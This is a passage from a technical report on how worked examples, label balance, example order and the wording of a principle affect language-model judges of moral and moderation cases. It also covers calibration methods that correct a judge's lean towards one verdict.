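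A Bayesian calculation can work out which answer the description suggests and then combine it with the possibility that every answer is "cat", so Liu's argument that no such calculation would find the correct answer and then discard it is too strong. The effect of position is better evidence against the Bayesian reading, because moving the "dog" example leaves the label counts unchanged. These models had no training in following instructions, and in an instruction-trained Llama model with its normal chat format, identical labels lowered accuracy by only 18 points compared with balanced ones.

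### Choice of cases: an error if equally apt sets disagree

Changing the examples should sometimes change the verdict. Suppose the designer replaces the job applicant with a teacher who praises a weak essay to spare a pupil's feelings, and labels the praise impermissible. This gives the judge a precedent against kind but false praise, so it should become stricter in the novel case. Replacing the poker player with a magician should leave the verdict the same, because it adds no information about praise.

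A designer can test for error by comparing equally apt sets of examples. Two sets are equally apt if people who understand the principle accept every verdict in both and think the sets explain the principle equally well for the cases at hand. These people need to decide this before they see the judge's verdicts, or they may call a set apt because they like its results. If the judge approves the novel with one set and rejects it with the other, its verdict depends on an arbitrary choice.

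As before, the designer should keep the label balance fixed and average over several orders. Having several people write example sets independently would also show how much a judge's verdicts depend on who wrote its prompt.

A judge may fail this test because it groups cases by the wrong feature. In Gao and Gao's experiments, some distinctions never became usable, however many examples the prompt had. One was the third letter of a word, which the model did not represent in a form the copying heads could use. If a judge doesn't represent the difference between a lie someone would welcome and one they would resent, it may match cases by topic instead. Two apt sets of examples on different topics could then move its verdicts in different directions.

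### What if nobody agrees on the right verdict?

Moral cases often have no agreed answer, but the tests for order and choice can still reveal errors because they compare the judge's verdicts with one another. A judge that approves the novel with the examples in one order and rejects it in another is inconsistent, whichever verdict is right. If the case is open, a probability near 0.5 in every order would be a better answer than confidently approving in one and confidently rejecting in the other.

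The test for label balance doesn't need an agreed answer either, but it does require knowing how the designer chose the examples, which a judge usually can't infer from the prompt. The designer could tell the judge that the balance is deliberate, but the judge might ignore this. Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that many models largely ignored a plain statement of how often a coin landed heads.

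A judge can pass all these tests and still be wrong. For example, a judge that always answers "impermissible" is perfectly consistent. A designer therefore also needs human verdicts on the cases where people agree.

A second objection comes from the debate about order effects in people. Some philosophers take these effects to show that intuitive moral judgments are unreliable. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, reject that argument. They argue that its principle is false on one reading, and on the other would also count against careful reasoning, testimony, memory and perception, which are sensitive to order too.

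Their objection is a good reason not to dismiss a judge entirely when reordering the examples changes some of its verdicts, but it is a weaker reason not to call those changes errors. A person who judges one case may discover a consideration that properly affects the next. A language-model judge receives all the examples before it answers, so reordering them gives it no new information.

The hardest objection is that two apt sets of examples may disagree because the principle itself is vague. One set may suggest that kindness excuses a lie, and another that a lie is wrong whenever someone relies on it. The principle in the running prompt fits both readings, so it leaves the case of the novel open. The judge may then have read each set correctly, and the fault is in the principle. More examples of the same kind won't fix it. The designer has to decide which reading is right and write it into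 the principle, or let the judge answer that the principle doesn't settle the case.

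## Do the examples matter more than the wording of the principle?

The published evidence doesn't support a general answer. In experiments that varied both a judge's instructions and its examples, which change helped more depended on the task and the model. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning usually flips fewer verdicts than a lopsided set of examples can, but some small models react strongly even to a change of answer letters. No published experiment appears to have varied the wording of a principle together with the choice, order and label balance of the examples.

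### Rewording the principle, adding to it, or changing the case

The principle in the running prompt forbids deceiving people "in a way they would object to if they knew the truth". A designer could reword it as "Deceiving someone is wrong if the person would object on learning the truth." This doesn't change the meaning, so it shouldn't change the verdicts.

Suppose the designer instead adds the sentence "A kind motive does not excuse a false answer that someone will rely on" to the principle. The principle now has more content, so the verdict on the novel may properly change. The verdict may also properly change if the designer leaves the principle alone but tells the judge that the man is about to send his book to publishers, because that is a new fact about the case.

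A change in the judge's verdict is clearly an error only when the principle has been reworded without changing its meaning. Worked examples are more like added content, so a fair comparison would measure their effect against that of a more detailed principle as well as that of a paraphrase.

### Instructions and examples for AI feedback

Lee and colleagues varied the instructions and the number of examples for a judge built on PaLM 2, an older Google model. The short instruction essentially asked which of two replies was better. The detailed one added content similar to the guidelines that companies give human raters. The table shows how often the judge chose the reply that people had preferred.

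| Task | Short instruction, no examples | Short instruction, two examples | Detailed instruction, no examples | Detailed instruction, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less harmful reply | 69.4% | 72.1% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| More helpful reply | 67.8% | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.3% |
| Better summary | 76.1% | 75.7% | 77.4% | 76.3% |

On harmlessness, two examples raised agreement by 2.7 points and the detailed instruction raised it by 0.7. Each score comes from 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons and has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the gain from the instruction could easily be due to chance. Using both did no better than using the examples alone.

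On summaries, the detailed instruction helped, but adding examples didn't. Adding eight examples to the detailed instruction lowered agreement to 69.8 per cent, 7.6 points below the instruction alone. Lee and colleagues checked that the longer prompts fitted within the model's input limit. They suggest that the judge could already recognise a good summary or a helpful reply, so the examples may have been a distraction.

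They also considered whether they had picked bad examples. They ran ten trials on summaries, each with the short instruction and a different randomly chosen example. The best agreement was 76.1 per cent, the same as with no example, so bad luck with one example is an unlikely explanation. But they reported only the best of the ten scores, so the trials don't show how much the choice of example mattered.

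Examples also gave no advantage on harmlessness when the judge reasoned before answering. With the detailed instruction and written reasoning, agreement was 70.1 per cent without examples and 69.2 per cent with two.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of label balance, because averaging over both orders of the replies largely removed any bias towards one answer. Examples could have a larger effect on a judge that gives absolute verdicts.

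### Policy text against past decisions in content moderation

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* makes a more recent comparison on ModerationBench, a collection of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Some prompts contained Bluesky's written policy, which has three parts: short descriptions of each kind of violation (242 words), the reasons behind the rules (1,574 words) and detailed rules with exceptions (1,198 words). Other prompts contained the short descriptions, along with past moderation decisions as worked examples.

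The researchers drew the examples at random, picked the most typical posts for each label, or retrieved the posts most similar to the one under review. Typical examples worked best for most models.

They scored the models by F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged posts that human annotators also judged harmful, and recall is the share of harmful posts that the model flagged. Then

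F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives results for about 1,000 randomly chosen posts, of which annotators judged 24 harmful. The counts can be calculated from the published precision, recall and flagging rates.

| Model | Guidance | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full policy | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Typical examples | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
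| Gemma 4 31B | Full policy | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Typical examples | 22 | 48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full policy | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typical examples | 21 | 56 | 0.42 |

Gemini's results with the policy and with the examples differ by only one false alarm. GPT-5.6 also has nearly the same F1 in both rows, but with examples it caught about 50% more harmful posts and raised almost twice as many false alarms. A platform might prefer the examples if it cares more about catching harmful posts than about wrongly flagging users, and the policy otherwise.

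Weaker models flagged far more posts when given examples. Qwen3.5 flagged about 3 per cent of the random posts with the full policy, 22 per cent with typical examples and 33 per cent with the most similar examples.

Label balance may explain part of this. Each full set of examples had ten posts for each of nine kinds of violation but only ten safe posts, so 90 per cent of the examples were violations. Violations are rare on the platform. A model that leans towards the majority label, or treats the examples as a sample of what users post, would flag too many posts.

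The open models also flagged too much because each post had three chances of being wrongly flagged. Their prompts couldn't hold 100 posts with images, so the researchers asked about sexual, graphic and hostile content separately and flagged a post if any of the three answers named a violation. If each question wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless posts, independently of the others, the three together would wrongly flag 8.7 per cent. Violations still made up 67 to 80 per cent of the examples in those prompts.

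The source of the examples may have mattered too. The safe examples came from verified accounts of organisations such as news media, universities and governments, which rarely write like ordinary users. A harmless but crude joke may therefore have looked more like the violations than like the safe examples. The violations were posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, and the annotators judged 16 per cent of a sample of such posts to be safe.

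Averaged over ten models, the false-alarm rate on random posts was 13.6 per cent with typical examples, 17.2 per cent with random ones and 28.7 per cent with the most similar ones. Label balance can't explain these differences, because all three kinds of examples had the same number of posts for each label. Across all the models, false alarms for rudeness rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with the most similar ones. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* attributes this to models matching surface features, such as particular words, instead of judging what the post was doing.

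Adding the detailed rules to the short descriptions had the opposite effect, roughly halving flagging rates and raising F1 by up to 25 per cent. The rules include exceptions, such as allowing crude language aimed at a situation rather than a person. Such an exception is hard to convey with ten rude posts and ten press releases as examples.

The written policy was also much cheaper. Running Gemini 3.5 on all 4,000 posts cost $41 with the full policy, $113 with typical examples and $494 with the most similar ones. The same three setups cost $63, $2,001 and $2,553 with GPT-5.6. Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower with typical examples than with the policy. Images in the examples account for much of the difference, so examples would add less cost and time for a judge of short written cases.

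Examples of harmful content also triggered refusals. Google's filters blocked 11.4 per cent of requests about posts that Bluesky had already moderated when the prompt contained examples, and at most 0.7 per cent when it contained policy text.

Gemma 4 chose the same label for 82.4 per cent of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, whether it was given the full policy or typical examples. In 27 cases it called a post safe with the policy and harmful with the examples, and the annotators agreed with the policy-based verdict in 22 of them.

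To save space, the researchers left the reasons and detailed rules out of the prompts with examples, so the experiment can't show whether examples add anything to a full policy, or whether a full policy would have stopped the examples from causing so many false alarms. A designer with a detailed written standard still has good reason to put it in the prompt before using space for examples. This advice is weaker for a judge of conduct, because it is harder to list the lies that a friend would forgive than the images that count as nudity.

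### Rewording the instructions for moral cases

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested how much language models' moral verdicts depend on wording. Using prompts with no worked examples, Hu gave four small open models 200 short descriptions of actions from the ETHICS dataset, about half of them immoral. The models answered (A) to flag an action or (B) to let it pass. Hu then reworded the instructions and, separately, swapped the two letters. Readers can calculate the acceptance rates in the table from the published error rates.

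| Model | Original prompt | Reworded instructions | Letters exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 5% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 71% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42% | 40% | 73% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 89% | 73% | 15% |

Rewording the principle changed the acceptance rate by 2 to 5 points in three models and by 16 in OLMo. Swapping the letters "A" and "B" changed it by 15 to 74 points. OLMo went from accepting nearly everything to flagging nearly everything, although the letters have no meaning related to right and wrong.

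The letters are part of the answer format, so their effect shouldn't count as an effect of the principle's wording. But someone comparing two wordings could easily confuse the two effects. If a designer rewrites the principle and also happens to list "impermissible" first in the new version, the verdicts may change for that reason alone.

Hu also tested chatbot prompts that only sound dangerous and prompts written to trick models. Across these and the moral cases, rewording left the model's main type of error unchanged in 11 of 12 tests, so a model that mostly raised false alarms usually still did. But false alarms can fall a long way without changing the main type of error. On the prompts that only sound dangerous, Llama's false-alarm rate fell from 97 to 49 per cent. Hu tried only one rewording, so the results don't show what a typical one would do.

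### Rewording the instructions for other judges

A judge that samples its answers may give different verdicts on the same prompt. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, therefore compared agreement between two wordings with agreement between two runs of the same wording. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The study tested 25 judges on 880 items. None of the items involved moral questions, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

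For Claude Haiku, two runs of the same instruction agreed on every statement, while runs with two different wordings agreed on 95.6 per cent. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 4.4 points. The average drop across judges was 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better reply and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. These averages leave out judges whose repeat runs agreed less than 90 per cent of the time.

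Rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 was much less stable, with an average loss of 18.1 points. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five ratings into high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. Most of the extra instability therefore came from having more ratings to move between. Other things being equal, a model that judges conduct with only two possible verdicts should be closer to 7.4 points.

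The loss varied widely between judges. On factual accuracy, it was 1.6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 11.4 for Llama 3 8B. Size didn't reliably predict stability among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Subtracting the judge's own noise has a drawback. Suppose a judge answers "yes" to one item with probability p under one wording and q under the other. Agreement between two runs of the same wording, averaged over the two wordings, is

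½ [p² + (1 − p)² + q² + (1 − q)²],

and agreement between the wordings is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The difference between them is (p − q)². If rewording lowers the probability of "permissible" for the novel from 0.75 to 0.40, the measured cost is 0.35², or about 0.12. A judge that always gives its more likely answer would flip, and its cost would be 1. The same change in probability can thus look eight times as large in a judge that doesn't sample. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn for this reason that noisy judges can seem insensitive to wording.

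### Changing how the judge answers, or what it reads

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tests four models on 2,939 everyday conflicts from Reddit, with five possible verdicts for each. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5 per cent. Moving the instructions changed 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

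Removing the instructions flipped 55 per cent of verdicts. The models then often gave advice without blaming anyone, and another model had to convert their replies into verdicts, which adds its own errors. None of these changes reworded a moral principle, and the prompts asked for the forum's verdicts without stating a principle like the one in the running prompt.

The researchers conclude that the format of the task matters more than how the story is told, but their samples make that comparison uncertain. They tested format on conflicts chosen so that four of the verdicts were equally common. This sample included many cases where everyone or no one was to blame, and those verdicts flipped most easily. In the full collection, more than half of the original verdicts blamed the other person, and those were the most stable.

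Even trivial edits to the story may have had some effect on the verdicts, though the researchers treat them as largely within the noise. The edits flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts, while the models' verdicts varied across three runs on 8.3 per cent of conflicts. These figures aren't directly comparable, because three runs give more chances for a disagreement than a single new verdict does. If each case has two plausible verdicts, noise of that size would flip only about 3 to 6 per cent of single verdicts.

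The changes in narrative perspective flipped about a quarter of verdicts, but they also removed the forum's vocabulary. In the first-person version, "Am I the asshole?" became "Am I at fault?" Someone can be partly at fault without deserving to be called an asshole, so some of those flips may be reasonable responses to a different question.

Other edits added possible evidence, such as a sentence saying that most people thought the narrator had overreacted, and flipped 10.8 per cent of verdicts. Sauter and Schirmer changed the facts more openly, for instance by making hostages the decision-maker's family. In most of the 22 models they tested, such changes made breaking a moral rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. In a small survey, people's choices shifted by 8 to 12 points. A judge should take such facts into account, so these figures don't measure error.

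### Why the figures can't be ranked

When three of the four examples were approvals, the acceptance rate of the video judge that Ahmad and colleagues tested rose 20 to 30 points above the human rate. Rewording lowered agreement by less than 10 points for most judges of factual accuracy. These results suggest that lopsided examples may do more damage than a paraphrase, but they don't measure the difference.

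The studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues gained 2.7 points of agreement from examples, but this is a net figure, and many more verdicts may have changed than it suggests. Flip rates depend on the number of possible verdicts and the share of close cases.

The studies also used different models. Hu tested models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the effect of a change of letters on OLMo is weak evidence of its effect on Gemini 3.5. Even within one study, the differences between models were larger than the difference between the average effects of examples and instructions.

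The sizes of the changes have no common unit either. Replacing "factually correct" with "accurate" is a much smaller change than adding 2,772 words of policy, and two examples are not comparable to a hundred. Changes to the examples are easier to compare with each other. In ordinary classification, replacing the examples affects accuracy about as much as reordering them. But nobody has decided how many new examples are equivalent to one new sentence in a principle.

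One practical way to compare the effects of wording and examples is to see how much each varies between competent designers. Ten designers could write the same principle in their own words while ten others chose examples for it, and a researcher could then measure which group's choices changed the verdicts more. The result would show a developer whether to spend more effort on the wording or on the examples.

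### Experiments that come close

*Mind the instructions* (2023) varied several parts of a prompt together on ordinary language tasks. The quality of the instructions had the largest effect on accuracy at every model size. Balancing the labels and adding examples raised accuracy on average, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

This result favours wording over examples, but the two were not varied equally. Better instructions were compared with worse ones, while balanced labels were compared with randomly drawn labels, which are sometimes balanced anyway. Large models were vulnerable when every example had the same label. The main comparison also used accuracy, which can hide changes in how lenient a judge is.

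*The ICL Consistency Test* (2023) includes many of the same factors and compares a model's predictions across prompts. Its prompts contain two or five examples, with balanced or randomly drawn labels, and some vary the instructions from one example to the next. A version for moral cases could reuse much of this design.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) tests each wording of a judge's prompt with the two candidate answers in both orders, but it does not vary the order of worked examples. It points out that testing many wordings in one answer order gives no information about the effect of that order, while testing half as many wordings in both orders takes the same number of calls and measures both effects.

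### A crossed experiment

A crossed experiment on moral cases would test every wording of the principle with every set of examples. Five people could write the principle from the same brief, and others could check that the five versions mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly requires prompt variants to share the same task, answer format and scoring. The experiment would therefore keep the answer words and their order fixed.

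Five more people could each supply three permissible and three impermissible cases. The researcher would make sets of four from each person's six cases, with one, two or three permissible verdicts in each set. This keeps the author and most of the cases the same while the balance of verdicts changes. Each set would appear in four orders, chosen so that each verdict comes last equally often.

That makes 5 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 300 prompts. With 200 new cases and two runs of each prompt, the judge would give 120,000 verdicts. Gemini 3.5 cost about one cent per verdict with Bluesky's full policy, and at that price the experiment would cost about $1,200. The repeat runs are needed to separate the effect of a prompt from random variation in the judge's verdicts.

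For each verdict, the researcher could then divide the log-odds into parts:

log-odds = case + wording + examples + (wording × examples) + noise.

The examples term would have parts for choice, order and balance. The product term, called an interaction, shows whether the effect of the examples depends on the wording. For instance, the judge might rely on its examples when the principle is vague and ignore them when the principle is precise.

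Whether the examples or the wording matter more can depend on how the two interact. The table shows invented acceptance rates for two wordings and two label balances, averaged over all other factors.

| Principle | Two of four examples permissible | Three of four examples permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 52% | 76% |
| New wording | 48% | 56% |

A researcher who starts with the original wording and balanced examples, and changes one thing at a time, will find that changing the balance moves the acceptance rate by 24 points and changing the wording moves it by only 4. A second researcher, who starts with the new wording and three permissible examples, will find that restoring the balance moves the rate by 8 points and restoring the original wording moves it by 20. Both measurements are correct, but the first researcher would tell a designer that the examples matter more, and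 the second would say that the wording does.

Averaging over the table gives 16 points for balance and 12 for wording. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of balance:

(56 − 48) − (76 − 52) = −16 points.

It is as large as the average effect of the balance, so a single ranking would mislead.

The pattern still wouldn't prove that the new wording makes the judge less responsive to its examples. Suppose the new wording always subtracts 0.3 from the log-odds of "permissible" and the third permissible example always adds 0.5, so the two effects don't interact in the log-odds. The table would still come out as shown if, with the original wording and balanced examples, 4 per cent of cases had log-odds between 0 and 0.3, 4 per cent between −0.2 and 0, and 20 per cent between −0.5 and −0.2. The researcher would need to record the log-odds as well as the verdicts to find out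 whether the new wording changes how the judge weighs its examples or the test set just has many close cases.

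## Can calibration remove the effects?

Calibration can remove much of a judge's overall bias towards one verdict, but not shifts that differ from case to case. It also needs a neutral reference point, which is hard to find for moral questions. Most of the evidence comes from text classification. In content moderation, which is closer to moral judgment, the results are mixed. No published experiment appears to have calibrated a model that judges conduct.

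### Subtracting the lean

If L(x) is the judge's log-odds of "permissible" for case x, and c is an estimate of its lean, then

calibrated log-odds = L(x) − c.

The judge now approves a case when L(x) is above c instead of above zero. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) points out that several well-known methods have this form and differ only in how they choose c.

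Zhao and colleagues introduced contextual calibration in 2021. They kept the prompt and its examples but replaced the new case with empty text such as "N/A". A model without a lean should then split its probability evenly between the answers. They divided each answer's probability for the real case by its probability for the empty one:

q(y) = p(y | case) / p(y | "N/A"), rescaled so that the answers sum to 1.

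Suppose the judge in the running example gives "permissible" a probability of 0.80 for "N/A" and 0.70 for the novel. Dividing the novel's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 for "permissible" and 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 for "impermissible". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives "permissible" a probability of 0.875 / 2.375 = 0.37, so the verdict changes to "impermissible". In log-odds, the corrected value for "permissible" is 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54.

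Calibration produced large gains on GPT-3, though these results are now mainly of historical interest. With four examples, the smallest version's accuracy on film reviews rose from 59.1 to 79.9 per cent, while the largest version's rose only from 93.6 to 94.3 per cent. When the largest version sorted news into four topics, its accuracy rose from 61.0 to 85.9 per cent, and the standard deviation across five sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. The smallest version's standard deviation on film reviews fell only from 10.2 points to 7.8, so its accuracy still depended heavily on the examples.

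Accuracy also depended on the choice of empty text. With one film review as an example, it was 66.5 per cent without calibration, 69.1 with the word "the" as the empty text, 74.2 with "N/A" and 79.4 with "the man." To reduce this dependence, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three empty texts.

### Random words and real cases

Fei and colleagues proposed domain-context calibration in 2023, because a subject's vocabulary can create a lean that "N/A" doesn't reveal. They drew random words from the texts to be classified and made 20 strings, each as long as an average text. They then averaged the model's probabilities over the strings and divided by the result:

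p̄(y) = (1/20) × Σⱼ p(y | random text j)

q(y) = p(y | case) / p̄(y), rescaled.

When given random words from the dataset of tweets described earlier, the model assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95. After this correction, a tweet counts as hateful only if the model assigns "hate" a probability above 0.95.

The method needs unlabelled texts, and about fifty were enough. It helped most where the vocabulary strongly biased the model towards particular labels. On three sets of tweets, about hate, irony and offensive language, it raised GPT-3's average macro-F1 from 47.4 to 61.8, compared with 49.8 for contextual calibration. For an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, given task instructions, it raised the score from 64.1 to 68.1, but contextual calibration lowered it to 56.7.

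Batch calibration, from Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, uses real cases instead of artificial text. The designer averages the judge's probabilities over M unlabelled cases:

p̄(y) = (1/M) × Σᵢ p(y | case i).

With two verdicts, the judge approves a case if its probability of "permissible" is above the batch average. Subtracting the average from each verdict's probability gives the same verdicts as dividing by it. The method needs no extra calls to the model, and about ten cases were enough for good results.

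The researchers compared the three methods on 13 language tasks, with one example per label in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy for two sizes of PaLM 2.

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Domain-context | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Batch calibration had the best average for both models, although it lowered the larger model's accuracy on three of the tasks. The two older methods often failed on tasks that involved comparing two texts. On one such task, judging whether a sentence answered a question, contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 81.2 to 56.9 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that when "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model classified the two as a match.

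A judge that compares replies with reference answers could have the same problem. The video judge that Ahmad and colleagues tested answers "Yes" when two answers match. If contextual calibration replaces both answers with "N/A", "Yes" is arguably correct, so the method would overestimate the judge's leniency and make it too strict.

### A correction that follows the examples

Some systems retrieve different examples for each new case, so the model's bias toward certain verdicts can change from case to case. Measuring it with three empty texts would then take three extra calls per case. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) avoids these calls by using probabilities the model already computes while reading the examples.

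Just before the model reads each example's verdict, it has a probability for that verdict. The surprise is

surprise = −ln p(verdict shown | this example and the earlier ones).

If the judge assigned "impermissible" a probability of 0.95 for the seller with the failing brakes, the surprise would be 0.05, compared with 0.92 if it assigned "permissible" only 0.40 for the poker player. In tests on four two-label datasets, the more surprising an added example's label was, the further it moved the model towards that label.

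A small neural network reads the sequence of surprises and produces an adjustment a(y) for each verdict:

ln q(y) = ln p(y | case) + a(y), with q rescaled.

The network learns the adjustments from labelled cases. With three retrieved examples per case, surprise calibration raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on eight datasets from 77.4 to 81.0 per cent. Batch calibration raised it to 78.8 per cent, and contextual calibration, repeated for every case, raised it to 78.2. Much of the gain from surprise calibration came from one dataset, where accuracy rose by 14 points, while four others improved by less than one point each.

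Tan and colleagues also found that the models tended to be biased against the most recent labels, which is the opposite of recency bias. A designer therefore shouldn't use a fixed correction that assumes the direction of the bias.

People would have to label the cases for a judge of conduct, and the network would learn their moral views along with the correction. If the judge always uses the same examples in the same order, the adjustment is the same for every case, as in the other methods.

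### Do instruction-tuned models still gain?

Newer tests suggest that calibration improves accuracy less in instruction-tuned models. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with and without instruction tuning. The prompts for yes-or-no questions had one "Yes" example and one "No" example. On average over four datasets, contextual calibration added 9.3 points to the untuned version's accuracy, and batch calibration added 13.3. Each method added about 1.7 points for the tuned version.

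RBCorr, the paper's own method, added 14.0 and 2.1 points. It subtracts each answer's average log-probability over 100 labelled questions in which each answer is correct equally often.

Calibration can greatly reduce a model's bias toward one answer while barely changing its accuracy. On questions about everyday knowledge, the tuned model's share of "Yes" answers was 12 points away from the correct 50 per cent. Contextual calibration reduced the gap to 3.5 points and RBCorr reduced it to 1.8, but both changed accuracy by less than one point.

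Designers also need to repeat the calibration whenever they change the prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova estimated corrections with one prompt format and applied them to another, for example from a prompt with no examples to one with two. Only about 10 per cent of these transfers kept at least 80 per cent of the original benefit. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) likewise uses a separate "N/A" query for each order in which the prompt lists the labels.

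Guo and Yuan tested more severe biases toward one label in five models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3.5 9B. The other three were diffusion models, which fill in hidden words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The prompts had eight examples with alternating labels, four of each. When the models had to label a set of texts as "safe" or "unsafe", and half the texts were safe, Llama still answered "safe" for only 10 per cent of the set and Qwen for none.

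Across 20 pairs of label words, there were 45 combinations of model and word pair in which the model gave nearly all cases the same label and its accuracy was close to chance. Contextual calibration fixed 16 of these, including 10 of the 19 for Llama and Qwen. Batch calibration restored a roughly even split between the labels in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the model's log-odds contained no usable information about the cases once the lean toward one label was removed.

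The result for batch calibration is less impressive than it looks, because half of the test cases had each label. Subtracting the average log-odds usually leaves a substantial share of cases on each side of zero, so the method was almost guaranteed to move the verdicts closer to that even split.

Calibration is also harder when a verdict word spans several tokens, as "impermissible" may. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes calibrating the probability of the whole word. Guo and Yuan tried this in 15 of the severe cases, and it fixed none of them.

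### When most cases really are impermissible

Batch calibration can't distinguish a judge that leans towards "impermissible" from a batch of mostly impermissible cases, because the average probability of "permissible" is low in both situations. The table gives an invented example in which 90 of 100 cases are impermissible and the judge gets every verdict right.

| Cases | Number | Probability of "permissible" | After batch calibration |
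|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible | 10 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Borderline wrongs | 30 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Clear wrongs | 60 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The average probability, 0.15, becomes the threshold, so the judge now accepts all 30 borderline wrong answers. Its acceptance rate rises from 10 to 40 per cent and its agreement with the correct verdicts falls from 100 to 70 per cent.

A designer who knows the true share of permissible cases, r, can adjust for it by multiplying the calibrated odds that a case is permissible by r / (1 − r). With r = 0.10, the probability that a borderline wrong is permissible falls to 0.17, and the judge rejects these cases again.

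But people may disagree about the true share of permissible cases. If the 30 borderline cases are kind lies, strict annotators might reject them all and call 10 per cent of the batch permissible, while lenient ones might accept them all and call 40 per cent permissible. With r = 0.40, the borderline cases get a probability of 0.56 and the judge approves them. Choosing r therefore decides the cases that people disagree about. Ordinary batch calibration also makes this choice, because leaving r out amounts to setting it at one half.

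Calibrating on a balanced set of labelled cases, as Bhatt and Ivanova did, stops the correction from depending on the mix of cases in the batch. But someone still has to label the balanced set. If a designer uses only cases on which everyone agrees, the set will contain few close cases, and the judge's bias may be different on those.

Content moderation provides some evidence that this problem occurs in practice. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, which label users' prompts or chatbots' replies as safe or unsafe. They measured the gap between each model's confidence and its accuracy. For example, a model that is 90 per cent confident but right only 70 per cent of the time has an error of 20 points.

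Batch calibration raised the average error of all six models that could classify users' prompts. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the WildGuard model's error rose from 6.3 to 30.6 points. Liu and colleagues suspect that uneven shares of safe and unsafe texts distorted the correction. The HarmBench result fits this explanation, because treating the batch average as neutral makes some harmful requests look safe.

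### Is an empty input neutral for a moral question?

Contextual calibration doesn't depend on the mix of cases in a batch, but it works only if a judge should give each verdict equal probability when the input is empty. That is doubtful for a judge of conduct, because "permissible" is a reasonable answer when the prompt contains no action to condemn.

When Liu and colleagues replaced a user's prompt with a single space, the guard model WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5 per cent. This may partly reflect bias towards "safe", but a blank message is in fact safe. Contextual calibration treats the whole figure as bias, so it counts a real prompt as safe only if WildGuard gives "safe" a probability above 99.5 per cent.

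Contextual calibration reduced WildGuard's error on HarmBench from 6.3 to 0.1 points, but raised it from 33.8 to 58.7 on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. Both changes are consistent with the model having started to call nearly everything unsafe. For the other five models that classified prompts, contextual calibration reduced the average error by 0.2 to 2.9 points. It increased the error for seven of the nine models that classified chatbots' replies.

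An ordinary harmless action, such as drinking a glass of water, wouldn't work as a reference point either, because it is clearly permissible. In a neutral case, the considerations on both sides would have to be equally strong, and identifying such a case takes the kind of moral judgment that the designer is trying to calibrate.

Random words from real cases have a different problem, because words such as "steals" and "lies" carry moral information even out of order. The first version of Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 18.2 per cent when the user's prompt was only the word "unsafe", compared with 75.5 per cent when it was only a space. If a test set contains many wrongs, its random words will probably suggest wrongdoing, and domain-context calibration will push every verdict towards "permissible". This partly corrects an unfair association, but it also discards some real evidence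 about the cases.

A designer who wants to remove only the effect of the worked examples could run the judge on an empty input twice, with and without them. Suppose "N/A" gets 0.70 for "permissible" without examples and 0.80 with them. The log-odds rise from 0.85 to 1.39, so the examples add 0.54. Subtracting 0.54 from the novel's log-odds of 0.85 leaves 0.31, a probability of 0.58, so the judge still approves the novel. With ordinary contextual calibration, the probability was 0.37 and the judge rejected it.

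Correcting for this difference doesn't assume that an empty input should get an even split, but it works only if the examples shift real cases about as much as they shift "N/A". It also leaves the judge's existing lean in place. Nobody appears to have tested it on moral cases.

### Shifts that a constant can't remove

We can divide the log-odds of a case into three parts:

log-odds = view of the case + shared lean + shift specific to the case.

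Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores can remove only a shift that is the same for every case, and it never changes how the cases rank. If a judge scores a forged doctor's note as more acceptable than praise for a dull novel, no threshold will approve the praise and reject the forgery.

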